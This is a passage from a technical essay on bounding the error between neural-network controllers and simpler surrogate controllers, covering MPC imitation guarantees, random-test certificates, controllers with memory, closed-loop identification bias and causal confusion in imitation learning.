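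In this research, the network approximates an MPC controller that engineers have analyzed. As with controller reduction, the theorems also apply when the surrogate is the analyzed controller and the network is the original. But if the network imitates the MPC controller too inaccurately, an engineer can train it further. Someone who wants to predict an existing network has to improve the surrogate instead, which usually makes the surrogate harder to understand.

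*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) gives two conditions for linear plants, which correspond to the last two cases of the scalar example. If the largest error over all permitted states is below a limit, the state converges to a neighborhood of the target. If the error's *Lipschitz constant* near the target is also below a limit, the state converges to the target. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. When the two controllers agree at the target, a small Lipschitz constant forces the error to shrink as the state approaches the target.

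They tested the conditions on two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and actions between −1 and 1:

| Case | Neurons | Largest error | Limit | Seconds to compute | Steepest slope of the error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 | 0.002 | 1.52 | 13 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| b | 42 | 0.007 | 1.78 | 225 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| c | 73 | 0.283 | 1.00 | 1,179 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
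| d | 62 | 0.009 | 0.72 | 825 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| e | 62 | 0.007 | 0.71 | 1,083 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| f | 63 | 0.031 | 0.47 | 2,126 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

All six networks easily meet the first condition, but it is undemanding here because Fabiani and Goulart calculated its limits with a setting that tolerates large errors and guarantees only very slow convergence. In cases a and b, the limit is larger than any permitted action, so a controller that did nothing would also pass. Such a controller would indeed be stable, since damped masses come to rest on their own, but passing is therefore little evidence about the network. The second condition is harder to meet, and the networks in cases c and f fail it. In simulation, their control cost is only about 0.001% higher than the MPC controller's, so failing the condition does not mean that a loop is unstable.

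Newer work covers nonlinear plants. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, bound the error everywhere from its values at the training points. Suppose that the network's error is at most ε₀ at every training point and that every permitted state lies within a distance h of one. Between the training point and the state, each controller's action changes by at most its Lipschitz constant times h. The error is therefore at most

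ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂)h,

where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the two controllers. The proof assumes that the MPC controller has such a constant, which is not guaranteed for a nonlinear plant, and that training reaches the accuracy ε₀ at every point.

To lower both ε₀ and the network's constant, they trained the network to match the MPC controller's actions and the slopes of those actions, and penalized large weights. They tested this on a pendulum with two state variables, using 350 training points. The network matched the MPC controller's actions and closed-loop behavior more closely than one trained on actions alone.

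The experiment tests the training method, because 350 points are too few to give a useful error bound. No matter how the points are arranged, some permitted state is at least 0.15 from the nearest one. To hold this pendulum upright against gravity, a controller must change its torque by more than 9.81 per radian. The MPC controller's constant alone therefore adds about 1.5 to the error bound, which is 15% of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, and the network's constant increases the bound further.

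Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use enough points to make the bound small. They choose the largest error they will tolerate, design an MPC controller that can withstand it, and then train the network. The MPC controller withstands the error by planning with safety margins. If, at each step, the plant multiplies differences between states by at most L, and the action error and outside noise together shift the state by at most w, the prediction can be off by up to w(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) after n steps, so the plan has to stay at least that far from every limit.

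Their main example is a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as state variables. They allowed an error of 0.05, a tenth of the control input's range. The MPC controller's steepest slope was about 3.15, and they held the network's below 3.5 during training, so the error can grow by at most the sum of the two, 6.65, per unit of distance from a training point. They required an error of at most 0.01 at the training points, which leaves 0.04 for growth between them. Every state in the permitted region therefore has to lie within 0.04/6.65 ≈ 0.006 of a training point, and covering the region took 6,417,883 points.

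In 100 new runs of 160 steps each, the largest error was 0.00086, about 58 times smaller than the allowed error. The network's state stayed close to the MPC controller's and never broke a limit. Evaluating the network took 0.59 milliseconds on average, compared with 20.73 milliseconds for the MPC controller.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The value of 3.15 is the steepest slope found at 10,000 sampled states, and a steeper spot between them would invalidate the bound. The MPC controller's actions may also jump or bend sharply where a different limit takes effect. The theorem therefore requires each state to have a nearby training point in the same smooth region, but the method doesn't check this. The plant must also have some random noise, so that the state almost never lands exactly on a boundary between regions.

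A linear surrogate would remove the weakest of these assumptions, because its slope can be read off directly. Bounding the network's slope is harder. Multiplying together the largest gain of each layer gives a valid bound, but the product may be far too large to be useful if the network was trained without a limit on its slope.

Safety margins can also make the analyzed controller much more cautious. In a second example, with a drone that moves only up and down, the prediction error can grow to 9.4 after 29 steps. Allowing for this error removes 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the permitted speed range at the end of the plan.

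### Four ways to bound the residual

Fabiani and Goulart find the largest error by exact optimization. Their networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on their weighted input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. For any fixed set of active units, the network is a linear formula. MPC for a linear plant with quadratic costs and linear limits is also piecewise linear. Fabiani and Goulart write every on-off choice as a 0-1 variable, and a solver finds the state where the network and MPC differ most, searching over every permitted state. The yes-or-no tests of a decision tree can be written the same way, so the search should work for readable surrogates too.

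The method doesn't work for smooth units or for MPC of nonlinear plants, and the number of on-off patterns can double with every unit. Fabiani and Goulart's networks had at most 73 neurons, compared with 512 hidden units in the pole-balancing network described at the start. Their slowest search for the largest error took 35 minutes. For a fixed number of actions, the search time depended only weakly on the number of state variables.

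*Bound propagation* gives up exactness for speed. It divides the state space into cells and finds two linear functions that bound the network's output from below and above at every state in each cell. Smaller cells give tighter bounds. For example, the output of a ReLU unit with input x between −1 and 1 never exceeds the line (x + 1)/2, but the line is 0.5 too high at x = 0. If the cell covers only −0.5 to 0.5, the line becomes (x + 0.5)/2 and the gap at x = 0 falls to 0.25. Subtracting a linear surrogate from both bounds gives limits on the residual. But loose bounds can fail to confirm that the residual is small even when it is, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables if all of them need a fine division.

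*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) uses such bounds without a surrogate. Its algorithm starts from a set of states, such as collisions, and works backward to enclose all the states from which the network could lead there within a given number of steps. *ReachNN* (2019) is closer to this question because it replaces the network with a simpler controller, a polynomial, and bounds the error of the replacement. An existing tool then encloses all the states the loop can reach, allowing for any error up to the bound. This predicts the network's behavior with a guarantee, although a polynomial in several variables may be no easier to read than the network.

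The Lipschitz method of Alsmeier and colleagues needs only a known maximum slope for each controller, so it works for almost any kind of network. Its bound is loose because it adds the two slopes, as if the controllers might move in opposite directions. For u = −0.70x and u = −0.65x, the slopes add up to 1.35, but the difference between the controllers has a slope of only 0.05, so the bound on the change in error is 27 times too large. Fabiani and Goulart avoid this by calculating the slope of the difference directly.

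The number of points the Lipschitz method needs also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In the reactor, a distance of 0.006 corresponds to about 67 points along each axis, so each additional state variable multiplies the total by 67. At 67 points per axis, Half Cheetah, the simulated runner with 17 measurements, would need about 10³¹ points.

### What random tests can establish

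Random testing can escape this growth if a guarantee for most starting states is enough. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, run the network's loop from p randomly chosen starting states. A run passes if the network's action stays within a tolerance of the MPC controller's at every step until the state is close to the target, where a simple controller with its own proof can take over. If a share m of the runs pass, *Hoeffding's inequality* implies that the true probability of passing is at least

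m − √(ln(2/α)/(2p)),

with confidence 1 − α.

Hertneck and colleagues applied the test to a simulated reactor with two state variables, an action range of 2 and a tolerance of 0.0051. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed. With α = 0.01, the square root is 0.0087 and the guaranteed share is 99.0%, so they could be 99% confident that the network's loop is stable and respects its limits from at least that share of starting states. The procedure, including training, took about 500 hours on a desktop computer. The design of the MPC controller was crucial, because an earlier method would have allowed a tolerance of at most 10⁻⁴¹.

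The formula does not depend on the number of state variables, so 34,980 runs would be enough for a plant of any size. But the guarantee covers only starting states drawn from the same distribution as those in the runs. The remaining 1% may include the states that matter most, such as those close to a limit.

Anyone who can run the original controller this often could instead count its failures, since Hoeffding's inequality applies to them too. Checking the residual gives a further reason to expect success after the run ends, because the surrogate's loop tolerates any residual up to the limit. The check also works on logs if the starting states were drawn independently, and operators can repeat it while the network is in use.

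*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) applies the same test to a controller that must choose an action every millisecond. The test runs use a learned model of the tool, so the guarantee covers the controller in feedback with that model, and errors in the model are a separate risk.

It matters whether the samples are whole runs or single states. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, sample single states. They measure the error by its cost, which is how much more expensive the network's plan is than the best one. If the extra cost is at most η|x|² + b in every state, with η small enough, the lowest achievable cost V obeys

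V(x') ≤ ρV(x) + b,

with ρ below 1. This has the same form as the scalar loop. The part of the error that shrinks with the state only slows convergence, and the constant part b determines how close to the target the state gets.

In their example, a controller regulates the water levels in two connected tanks. They divided the starting states into regions and drew 165 samples from each, which gives 99% confidence that the bound on the extra cost holds for at least 95% of the states in a region. Wang and colleagues point out that this alone does not establish stability. The theorem needs the bound to hold in every state, and if the exceptions lie near the target, every run might pass through them.

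Estimating the largest error from random samples has a similar weakness, which gets worse with dimension. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues show that the chance of missing the maximum falls exponentially with the number of samples, but the rate depends on how much of the state space has an error close to the maximum. Suppose this region spans a tenth of the range of each state variable. With two variables, it takes up 1% of the space, and 459 random samples will hit it with 99% probability. With four variables, it takes about 46,000 samples to reach the same probability, and with eight it takes about 460 million. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues recommend searching for the maximum with an optimization algorithm instead, though this may also miss it.

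### Controllers with memory

So far, the controller's action has depended only on the current state. Many controllers also carry internal variables from step to step, because one measurement doesn't give the whole state or because the network is recurrent, meaning it feeds some of its output back in at the next step. The residual then depends on the entire history of measurements.

Two such controllers can give identical outputs on one history and still behave differently afterwards. Suppose the surrogate is u = −0.7x and the original is u = −0.7a, where a is a running average of the measurements with the update a' = 0.9a + 0.1x. In a bench test with a constant measurement, their outputs are equal once the average has settled. In the loop with the plant x' = 1.2x + u, the surrogate halves the state at every step. The original reacts too late, so the state oscillates with an amplitude that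 grows by about 7% per step.

A useful comparison has to be based on how past measurements affect future actions, as the Hankel singular values are for linear controllers. Comparing the hidden variables directly would not help, since their units are arbitrary. Nonlinear controllers have no general counterpart of these values and their error bound that is as simple to compute. Nonlinear versions of the Gramians exist, but computing them usually requires solving partial differential equations over the whole state space, while the linear theory needs two matrix equations.

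The linear bound is still useful when all of the network's memory is in a stable linear part, followed by layers without memory. Suppose those layers stretch differences by at most a factor L. If balanced truncation drops some of the linear part's variables, the peak gain of the resulting error in the action is at most

2L(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ).

In an ordinary recurrent network, the nonlinear layers also update the memory, so errors in the memory accumulate as gaps between trajectories do. If the update contracts at a rate r, the accumulated error is at most 1/(1 − r) times the largest error added in a single step.

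Input-to-state stability extends easily to controllers with memory. The state of the surrogate's loop then includes both the plant's state and the surrogate's memory, and the residual is the difference between the two controllers' actions when both receive the same measurements. If this loop is input-to-state stable and the residual stays small throughout a run of the original, the conclusion holds as before. Showing that the residual is small for every possible run is much harder, because the search has to cover measurement histories. A history of 80 steps with one measurement each has 80 dimensions. Random tests of whole runs remain practical because the number of runs they need does not depend on dimension.

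*Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (Xie, Krupa and Bemporad, 2026) replaces a controller that has memory with a small recurrent network. The original controller combines MPC with a Kalman filter, which estimates the full state from noisy measurements. The plant is a simulated reactor with two state variables, only one of which the controller can measure. The surrogate receives the same measurements, and Xie and colleagues trained it on 100 runs of 80 steps.

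They trained a Lyapunov function for the surrogate's loop at the same time. Requiring V to fall at every step would have been too strict for the simple quadratic function they used, so they required

τVₜ₊₂ + Vₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + τ)Vₜ − Sₜ,

where τ is a learned number that is at least zero, and Sₜ is positive away from the target. V may rise for one step if it falls enough over two. They prove that if this inequality holds up to an allowance for measurement noise, the state ends up in a bounded region around the target.

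They then tested the inequality in 150,000 simulated runs, and it held in all of them. This gives 99.9999% confidence that it fails in at most one new run in 10,000. The surrogate was also more than 3,000 times faster than the original. The guarantee shows that the surrogate is a good replacement, but it covers only the surrogate's own loop and not the original's, because it does not bound the residual.

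A further experiment shows that training for stability can make a surrogate worse at prediction. Xie and colleagues weakened the original controller by limiting it to planning one step ahead, and trained two surrogates to imitate it, one of them with the extra training for stability. From 2,000 starting states, all three controllers reached the target in 1,208 cases and all three failed in 691. In the remaining 101 cases, only the surrogate trained for stability succeeded. That made it the best controller of the three, but it wrongly predicted that the original would succeed in those 101 cases. The surrogate trained only to imitate predicted the right outcome in all 2,000.

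## What goes wrong when the surrogate is fitted to records of the running loop?

A thermostat turns the heating down as a room gets warmer. In a year of records, though, the warmest days indoors may also be the days with the most heating, because someone had set a higher target. A surrogate fitted to those records without the targets would heat more when the room is warmer. Its response would have the wrong sign even with millions of exact readings.

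A surrogate fitted to a neural controller's logs can go wrong in the same way. Guarantees based on a small residual don't help, because the residual estimated from the logs may be wrong.

### Two relations in one record

Every recorded pair of measurement and action satisfies both the plant's equation, y = Gu + v, and the controller's, u = Ky + e. A line fitted to the pairs can end up close to either one.

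In the heated room, let y be the temperature and u the heating power, both measured from their usual values, with G = 1 and K = −2. The weather enters through v and a changed target through e. A cold spell with v = −3 gives y = −1 and u = 2, which lies on the controller's line, u = −2y. A higher target with e = 3 gives y = 1 and u = 1, which lies on the plant's line, u = y. The least-squares line through the origin, fitted to these two points, has a slope equal to the sum of uy divided by the sum of y², which is (−2 + 1)/(1 + 1) = −0.5.

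As before, the loop gives y = (Ge + v)/(1 − GK), and the action is u = (e + Kv)/(1 − GK).

At a single frequency, each signal is a complex number that represents its size and timing. The regression of u on y is the average of uy* divided by the average of |y|², where the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. If v and e are unrelated, their cross terms average to zero. The factor 1/|1 − GK|² cancels, which leaves

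K̂ = (K Sv + G* Se) / (Sv + |G|² Se),

where Sv and Se are the powers of v and e, meaning their mean squared sizes at that frequency. Since G* equals |G|²/G, this is a weighted average of K and 1/G, with weights Sv and |G|²Se. If e vanishes, the estimate is K. If v vanishes, it is 1/G, the inverse of the plant.

When v and e have equal power in the heated room, the estimate is −0.5, the same value the two points gave. If v has half the power of e, the estimate is zero, as if there were no feedback. If v has a quarter of the power, the estimate is +0.4, which has the wrong sign. More data will not help, because the number of records does not appear in the formula. To bring the estimate within 10% of the true −2, v needs 14 times the power of e.

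The bias also pulls the surrogate's loop toward the edge of stability, which it reaches at K̂ = 1/G because 1 − GK̂ is then zero.

Engineers first met this problem when they were fitting models of the plant rather than the controller. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, point out that methods that ignore the order of cause and effect, such as spectral analysis, can return the inverse of the feedback. Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data*, describe a company that wanted better control of the level of molten metal in a casting mold and fitted models to data from normal operation. Controllers designed on those models worked very badly because the fitted model was close to the negative inverse of the existing controller. (The minus sign comes from their convention for the feedback.)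 Engineers then added a test signal to the valve at a few frequencies. When they used only the data at those frequencies, the fitted model came close to the theoretical one.

### When neural policies are affected

The signal e is the part of the action that the surrogate's inputs do not explain. If the policy is deterministic and has no memory, and the surrogate uses all of the policy's inputs, then e is zero and the bias disappears, however noisy the plant is. Exploration noise, omitted inputs and hidden memory can each cause the bias again.

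Exploration noise is the random variation that reinforcement learning adds to actions so that the policy tries new ones. Whether it biases the fit depends on timing. Suppose the scalar plant now has a disturbance w, so that x' = 1.2x + u + w, and the original policy is u = −0.7x + e, where e is the exploration noise. If e is drawn afresh at every step, the current state depends only on earlier values of e, and a regression of the current action on the current state correctly gives −0.7. This works because an action affects the state only one step later. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, lists such a delay among the standard assumptions of closed-loop identification.

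The bias returns if the exploration noise drifts from step to step. It also returns if the log stores only averages over many control steps, because the plant then has time to respond within a single record, as the heated room does.

Omitted inputs usually do drift. Suppose that e comes from an unrecorded target that keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, and that e and w both have variance 1. The regression gives

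−0.7 + Cov(e, x)/Var(x) = −0.7 + 1.64/4.85 = −0.36,

about half the true coefficient. The surrogate's loop factor is then 0.84 instead of 0.5. Under a constant push of size 1, the surrogate's loop settles at 6.2 and the original's at 2. With an even slower target and less plant noise, the estimate approaches −0.2. This is the inverse plant for slow signals, since a push of −0.2x is exactly what holds the state still.

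A surrogate can create this problem when it leaves out one of the network's inputs to stay readable. That input's effect then becomes part of e, even when the network is deterministic and the log is complete. ORCAID drops measurements that contribute little to the fit. This is harmless if a dropped measurement is unrelated to the remaining ones, but in a feedback loop they are often related.

Hidden memory is harder to analyze. If the network stores a running average of past measurements, that average is part of e for any surrogate without memory. The average also depends on past values of v, so the cross terms no longer average to zero and the formula for K̂ does not apply. The fit can still be badly wrong, but it is no longer simply biased toward the inverse plant.

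### Records that fit several controllers

Removing e does not guarantee that the records determine the controller. Suppose the original is u = −0.7x and there is no noise anywhere. The state halves at every step, and so does the action. The rule "repeat half the previous action" therefore predicts every recorded action after the first perfectly, although it never looks at the state. More generally, the surrogate

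uₜ = a xₜ + b uₜ₋₁

fits without error whenever a = −0.7 + 1.4b. In the surrogate's own loop, a disturbance has one part that shrinks by half at each step and another that is multiplied by 2.4b:

| Surrogate | Error on the records | Long-run change in a disturbance per step |
|---|---|---|
| uₜ = −0.70xₜ | 0 | × 0.5 |
| uₜ = −0.35xₜ + 0.25uₜ₋₁ | 0 | × 0.6 |
| uₜ = 0.50uₜ₋₁ | 0 | × 1.2 |
| uₜ = 0.70xₜ + uₜ₋₁ | 0 | × 2.4 |

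Preferring a short formula does not settle the matter, because uₜ = 0.50uₜ₋₁ is as short as the true controller.

The example mirrors one from Gustavsson and colleagues, in which the plant is y(t) + a y(t − 1) = b u(t − 1) + noise, under the feedback u = gy. For any number γ, the values a + γg and b + γ fit exactly as well as a and b. Knowing g doesn't help, but switching between two values of g during the experiment does. It is also impossible to tell from the records afterwards whether the answer was unique, because this depends on the true order of the system.

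The equivalent for controllers is to vary the plant. If half of the scalar runs came from a lighter load, with a plant factor of 1.1, those runs would require a = −0.7 + 1.75b. Only b = 0 satisfies both conditions, so only the true controller would fit all the runs.

In practice, two policies more often nearly agree on the log than agree exactly. A good controller keeps the state close to its target, so the log contains few states far from it. If the state never leaves the range from −0.01 to 0.01, the actions of u = −0.7x and u = −0.1x never differ by more than 0.006, but under u = −0.1x the state grows by 10% per step.

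The remedy is excitation, and it matters where the excitation enters. A disturbance to the plant changes the measurements and shows how the controller responds to them. Noise added to the action shows how the plant responds. Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, calculated the precision of a plant estimate and found that only the part of the input caused by the external signal reduces the variance. Exchanging plant and controller in their formula gives, for a surrogate of order n and N records,

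variance of K̂ ≈ (n/N) |1 − GK|² Se/Sv.

Strong feedback makes the estimate less precise because it makes |1 − GK| large. In *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024) similarly find that plant estimates are inaccurate at the frequencies where control is good. With G = 1, |1 − GK|² is 9 for K = −2 and 441 for K = −20, so the stronger controller needs 49 times as many records for the same absolute precision.

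This is less damaging for a controller than it looks, however, because feedback reduces the effect of errors in the controller to the same extent that it makes them harder to detect. In the small-gain test, the loop multiplies an error in K by |G/(1 − GK)|. The typical error in K is itself proportional to |1 − GK|, so the two factors cancel. The typical product is |G|√(nSe/(N Sv)), which doesn't depend on the strength of the feedback. The cancellation holds only in the loop that produced the records. With a different plant, an error that was hard to detect in the old loop may have a large effect.

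### Methods borrowed from plant identification

Control engineers have three main ways to identify a plant from closed-loop records: the direct, indirect and joint input-output methods. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) puts them into one framework and shows that most of them differ only in how they parameterize the dynamics and the noise. These methods were designed to identify the plant, G. Using them to identify the controller, K, means swapping the roles of plant and controller, and some of the guarantees no longer hold after the swap.

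The *direct* method fits a model to inputs and outputs as if there were no feedback. According to Enqvist, its estimate converges to the true plant as the number of records grows, if the loop has enough excitation and the model can represent both the plant and its noise. He illustrates this with 10,000 samples from a loop with a first-order plant and second-order noise. A model with the right plant order but simplified noise gave a biased estimate. A model that also had the right noise order was accurate, as was a very large model that he reduced to first order by balanced truncation.

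Transferred to controllers, the direct method has to model e. In the example with the unrecorded target, e keeps 90% of its previous value, and the previous value was uₜ₋₁ + 0.7xₜ₋₁. The action is therefore

uₜ = −0.70xₜ + 0.63xₜ₋₁ + 0.90uₜ₋₁ + nₜ,

where nₜ is fresh noise. A regression on all three terms recovers these coefficients, including the −0.70 that the simpler regression had turned into −0.36. The other two terms describe the drifting target and do not belong in the surrogate.

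This works only because w disturbs the plant. Without w, the current state would follow exactly from the previous state and action, and many combinations of coefficients would fit. The standard error of the first coefficient is σ_n/(σ_w√N), where σ_n and σ_w are the standard deviations of n and w. If σ_n is ten times σ_w, it takes 10,000 steps to reach a standard error of 0.1.

As with Enqvist's large model, one could build a surrogate by first fitting a flexible model of the controller and its noise, then simplifying it. If a simple surrogate is fitted directly to the log, its few coefficients will also reflect the effects of e.

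The *indirect* method requires a recorded external signal and knowledge of the other half of the loop. To identify a plant, engineers add a known signal to the action, fit a model of the closed loop's response to that signal, and calculate the plant from the fitted model and the known controller. The fit has no feedback bias because the external signal is unrelated to the noise.

To find a controller, the signal has to act on the plant's side, like a series of recorded pushes on the cart, and the plant has to be known. Let Q be the closed loop's response from a known disturbance in v to the action. Then

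Q = K/(1 − GK), so K = Q/(1 + GQ).

For the heated room, Q is −2/3 and the formula returns −2. But the last step can magnify errors. If the engineer uses 1.1 for G, the result is −2.5, so a 10% error in the plant becomes a 25% error in the controller. With K = −20, overestimating G by 5% makes the denominator zero. An engineer who relies on a simulator for G therefore needs it to be very accurate when the feedback is strong.

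The *joint input-output* method treats both the action and the measurement as outputs of the loop, and it needs no plant model. An engineer fits the effect of a recorded disturbance on each, then divides the effect on the action by the effect on the measurement. In the room, a disturbance of 1 changes the heating by −2/3 and the temperature by 1/3, so the ratio is −2.

Anderson and Gevers (1982), in *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback*, analyze a version that needs no recorded disturbance and identifies the plant and the controller together from how the two signals vary over time. They remark that the controller is usually an unnecessary by-product, but here it is the goal, so no exchange of roles is needed. Both halves of the loop must be linear and unchanging, the loop must contain a delay, and v and e must be unrelated. This last condition fails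 if, for example, a drone's controller uses a wind sensor that the log leaves out, because the wind affects both v and e. Anderson and Gevers show that the plant can still be identifiable in such a case, but different controllers then fit the same data.

### Instrumental variables

The ratio in the joint method is an example of instrumental variable estimation, a technique from statistics. An *instrumental variable* is a signal z that influences the measurement but is unrelated to e. The estimate is the average of uz divided by the average of yz, and e drops out of the numerator because it is unrelated to z.

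In the scalar example, a recorded push wₜ₋₁ can serve as the instrument. It moves the next state by its full size and, through the controller, moves the next action by −0.7 times as much. The ratio of the action's change to the state's change is therefore −0.7, even though the target drifts and is unmodeled. Exploration noise would be the wrong instrument. In the heated room, it moves the temperature and the heating equally, so the ratio would be 1, which is the inverse plant. If the log contains the exploration noise, it is better to subtract that noise from the recorded action.

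In *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models*, Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh (2026) identify a plant from a single run, using a signal added to the action as the instrument. The plant may be unstable, and the controller may be unknown and even nonlinear. Their error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, apart from logarithmic factors and the effect of cutting off the model at a finite length. They warn that even when a controller stabilizes the plant, the injected signal can be a weak instrument, meaning it carries little information about the plant, and the method then needs many more samples.

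The theorem allows a nonlinear controller only because the unknown part, the plant, is linear. If the controller is the unknown part instead, the plant can be nonlinear but the controller must be linear, which a neural network generally is not. A linear surrogate fitted to the network with an instrument gives some average of the network's slopes, and this average depends on which states the instrument reaches.

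Nonlinearity also distorts the *two-stage method*, which Gevers and colleagues include in their comparison. Applied to a controller, this method first predicts the measurement from the external signal and then fits the action to that prediction. Suppose the network pushes with full force to the left or right depending on which way the pole leans. The actual lean scatters around the predicted one, so when the predicted lean is near upright, the network sometimes pushes left and sometimes right for the same prediction. The surrogate fits the average push, which changes gradually from one side to the other, and so shows a smooth response that the network does not have.

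### Methods for nonlinear loops

Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, have extended the indirect method to nonlinear plants. They build the plant model from a copy of the known controller K and a trainable network S that is stable by design:

ŷ = S(û − K(ŷ)).

In the true loop, S is the response of the measurement to the external signal. Training S therefore requires only the external signal and the measurements, not the noisy recorded actions. If K is stable and never stretches differences between its inputs by more than a fixed factor, models of this form cover exactly the plants that K stabilizes. In linear loops, the method converges to the true plant under the usual conditions on the data. In nonlinear loops, a bias remains, but it shrinks with the square of the noise.

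Their first experiment uses an unstable plant, x' = 3x + tanh(x) + u, with 40 training runs per method. When they fitted an ordinary network directly to the recorded actions and measurements, the original controller failed to stabilize the resulting model in 25% of the runs. The failure rate was 2.5% when they trained such a network inside a simulated loop with the controller, and zero with their own models. Both direct methods they tried also missed the plant's most important property, its instability, and learned a plant that is stable without control.

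A second experiment used a simulated robot whose velocity is hidden. A perfect prediction scores 100, and always predicting the average scores 0. As the measurement noise rose from 0.1 to 2, the score of the direct version of the method fell from 82.9 to −7.0, while that of the indirect version fell from 86.7 to 60.9. With a weak external signal and no noise, the direct version scored −28 on the plant alone but did well when tested in feedback with the original controller. Feedback masked the model's error, so the good result in the original loop was no evidence that the model was right.

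For controllers, the exchanged version would combine a known plant with a trainable stable network. Every such model would then be guaranteed stable only if the *plant* were stable on its own, so the guarantee would cover a robot slowed by friction but not a pole balanced on a cart. For linear systems, the older Youla-Kučera parameterization describes all the controllers that stabilize a given plant, even an unstable one. The recovered controller would also be another neural network, so someone would still have to distill it into a readable surrogate, but they could query it freely, without e.

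The direct approach is simpler and may do well enough when the bias is small. Dahdah and Forbes (2024) accept this in *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation*, where they develop an indirect method for nonlinear plants under a known linear controller. For a deterministic policy with a complete log, I expect the direct fit to be the right choice if the logged disturbances vary enough.

### Causal confusion

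*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) named a related failure in imitation learning. In its standard example, a network learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light, but when it drives by itself, the light comes on only after it has braked. A network trained without the dashboard has to rely on the road, so it can drive better despite having less information.

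De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect on standard control tasks and games by adding the previous action to the imitator's inputs. The rule uₜ = 0.50uₜ₋₁ is a minimal version of this failure, which Wen and colleagues later called the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). The failure does not require any e. It is caused by a lack of excitation, since the previous action and the current state carry nearly the same information in the records. De Haan and colleagues resolved the ambiguity with new information, either by asking the expert about selected states or by running candidate policies in the environment.

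In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. They argue that the failure is another form of distribution shift, in which the imitator relies on inputs that predict the action well in the records but change once the imitator is in control. Under both accounts, the copycat rule is exactly right on the recorded states and wrong after the first disturbance, and enough varied disturbances in the records would have ruled it out.

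The thermostat's problem is different, because no amount of data removes a bias caused by e. Swamy and colleagues studied this case in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022), where a disturbance to the expert's actions lasts for more than one step and creates false correlations between states and actions. They correct for this by using past states as instrumental variables, which requires neither a record of the disturbance nor further access to the expert.

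Past states are valid instruments only if the noise's correlation over time dies out quickly. In the scalar example, if e is correlated only with its immediate predecessor, the previous state is uncorrelated with the current e, so using it as the instrument gives the correct −0.7. With the target that keeps 90% of its value at each step, the same instrument gives −0.34, slightly worse than the −0.36 from ordinary regression.

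## Which data make a surrogate accurate where the loop is sensitive?

A surrogate with only a few coefficients can't match a neural controller everywhere, so the data and the fitting objective determine where it errs. Suppose the plant is x' = 1.2x + u + w, where w is a constant push, and the original is the curved function u = −0.5x − 0.3x³. The surrogate is a straight line, u = −kx. Least squares gives k = 0.68 if the recorded states cover the range from −1 to 1 evenly, and k = 0.507 if they cover only −0.2 to 0.2. The two lines make very different predictions of where the state settles:

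| Controller | Settled state, push of 0.03 | Settled state, push of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.099 | 1.00 |
| Line fitted from −1 to 1 | 0.063 | 1.25 |
| Line fitted from −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.098 | 1.95 |

The second line is almost perfect for the small push and wrong by a factor of two for the large one. In each case, the gap equals the action error at the original's settled state divided by k − 0.2. The loop therefore doubles the first line's action errors and more than triples the second's. To predict the loop well under given conditions, a surrogate needs data from those conditions or an objective that accounts for this amplification.

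### Experiments in the loop

Control engineers faced the same choice with plant models. In *identification for control*, they judge a plant model by how well the controller designed from it performs. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, compared experiments by this standard. They measured how far the loop's output strays from what it would be if the same design rule were applied to the exact plant. They assumed that the model can represent the plant exactly, so only noise causes errors. If the controller depends smoothly on the models of both the plant and its noise, the best experiment runs in closed loop.

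For example, suppose the plant is x' = ax + bu + w, with a = 0.9, b = 1 and random noise w of variance 1. The design rule chooses u to cancel the ax term, so the ideal controller is u = −0.9x. An engineer who has only estimates â and b̂ of a and b will instead use u = −(â/b̂)x, and the error in the coefficient is (â − 0.9b̂)/b̂. Errors in â and b̂ therefore do no harm if they cancel in â − 0.9b̂.

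If the ideal controller runs during the experiment, with a test signal r added to its action, the plant follows x' = (a − 0.9b)x + br + w. The engineer can then estimate a − 0.9b directly from how x' varies with x. With a test signal of variance 0.1 and N records, the controller error has a variance of about 0.9/N. In open loop, with the same test signal as the only input, that variance is about 8.3/N, so the engineer needs about nine times as many records for the same precision. An open-loop input with the same variance as the closed-loop input would give about the same precision as the closed-loop experiment, but the variance of the state would be more than nine times as large.

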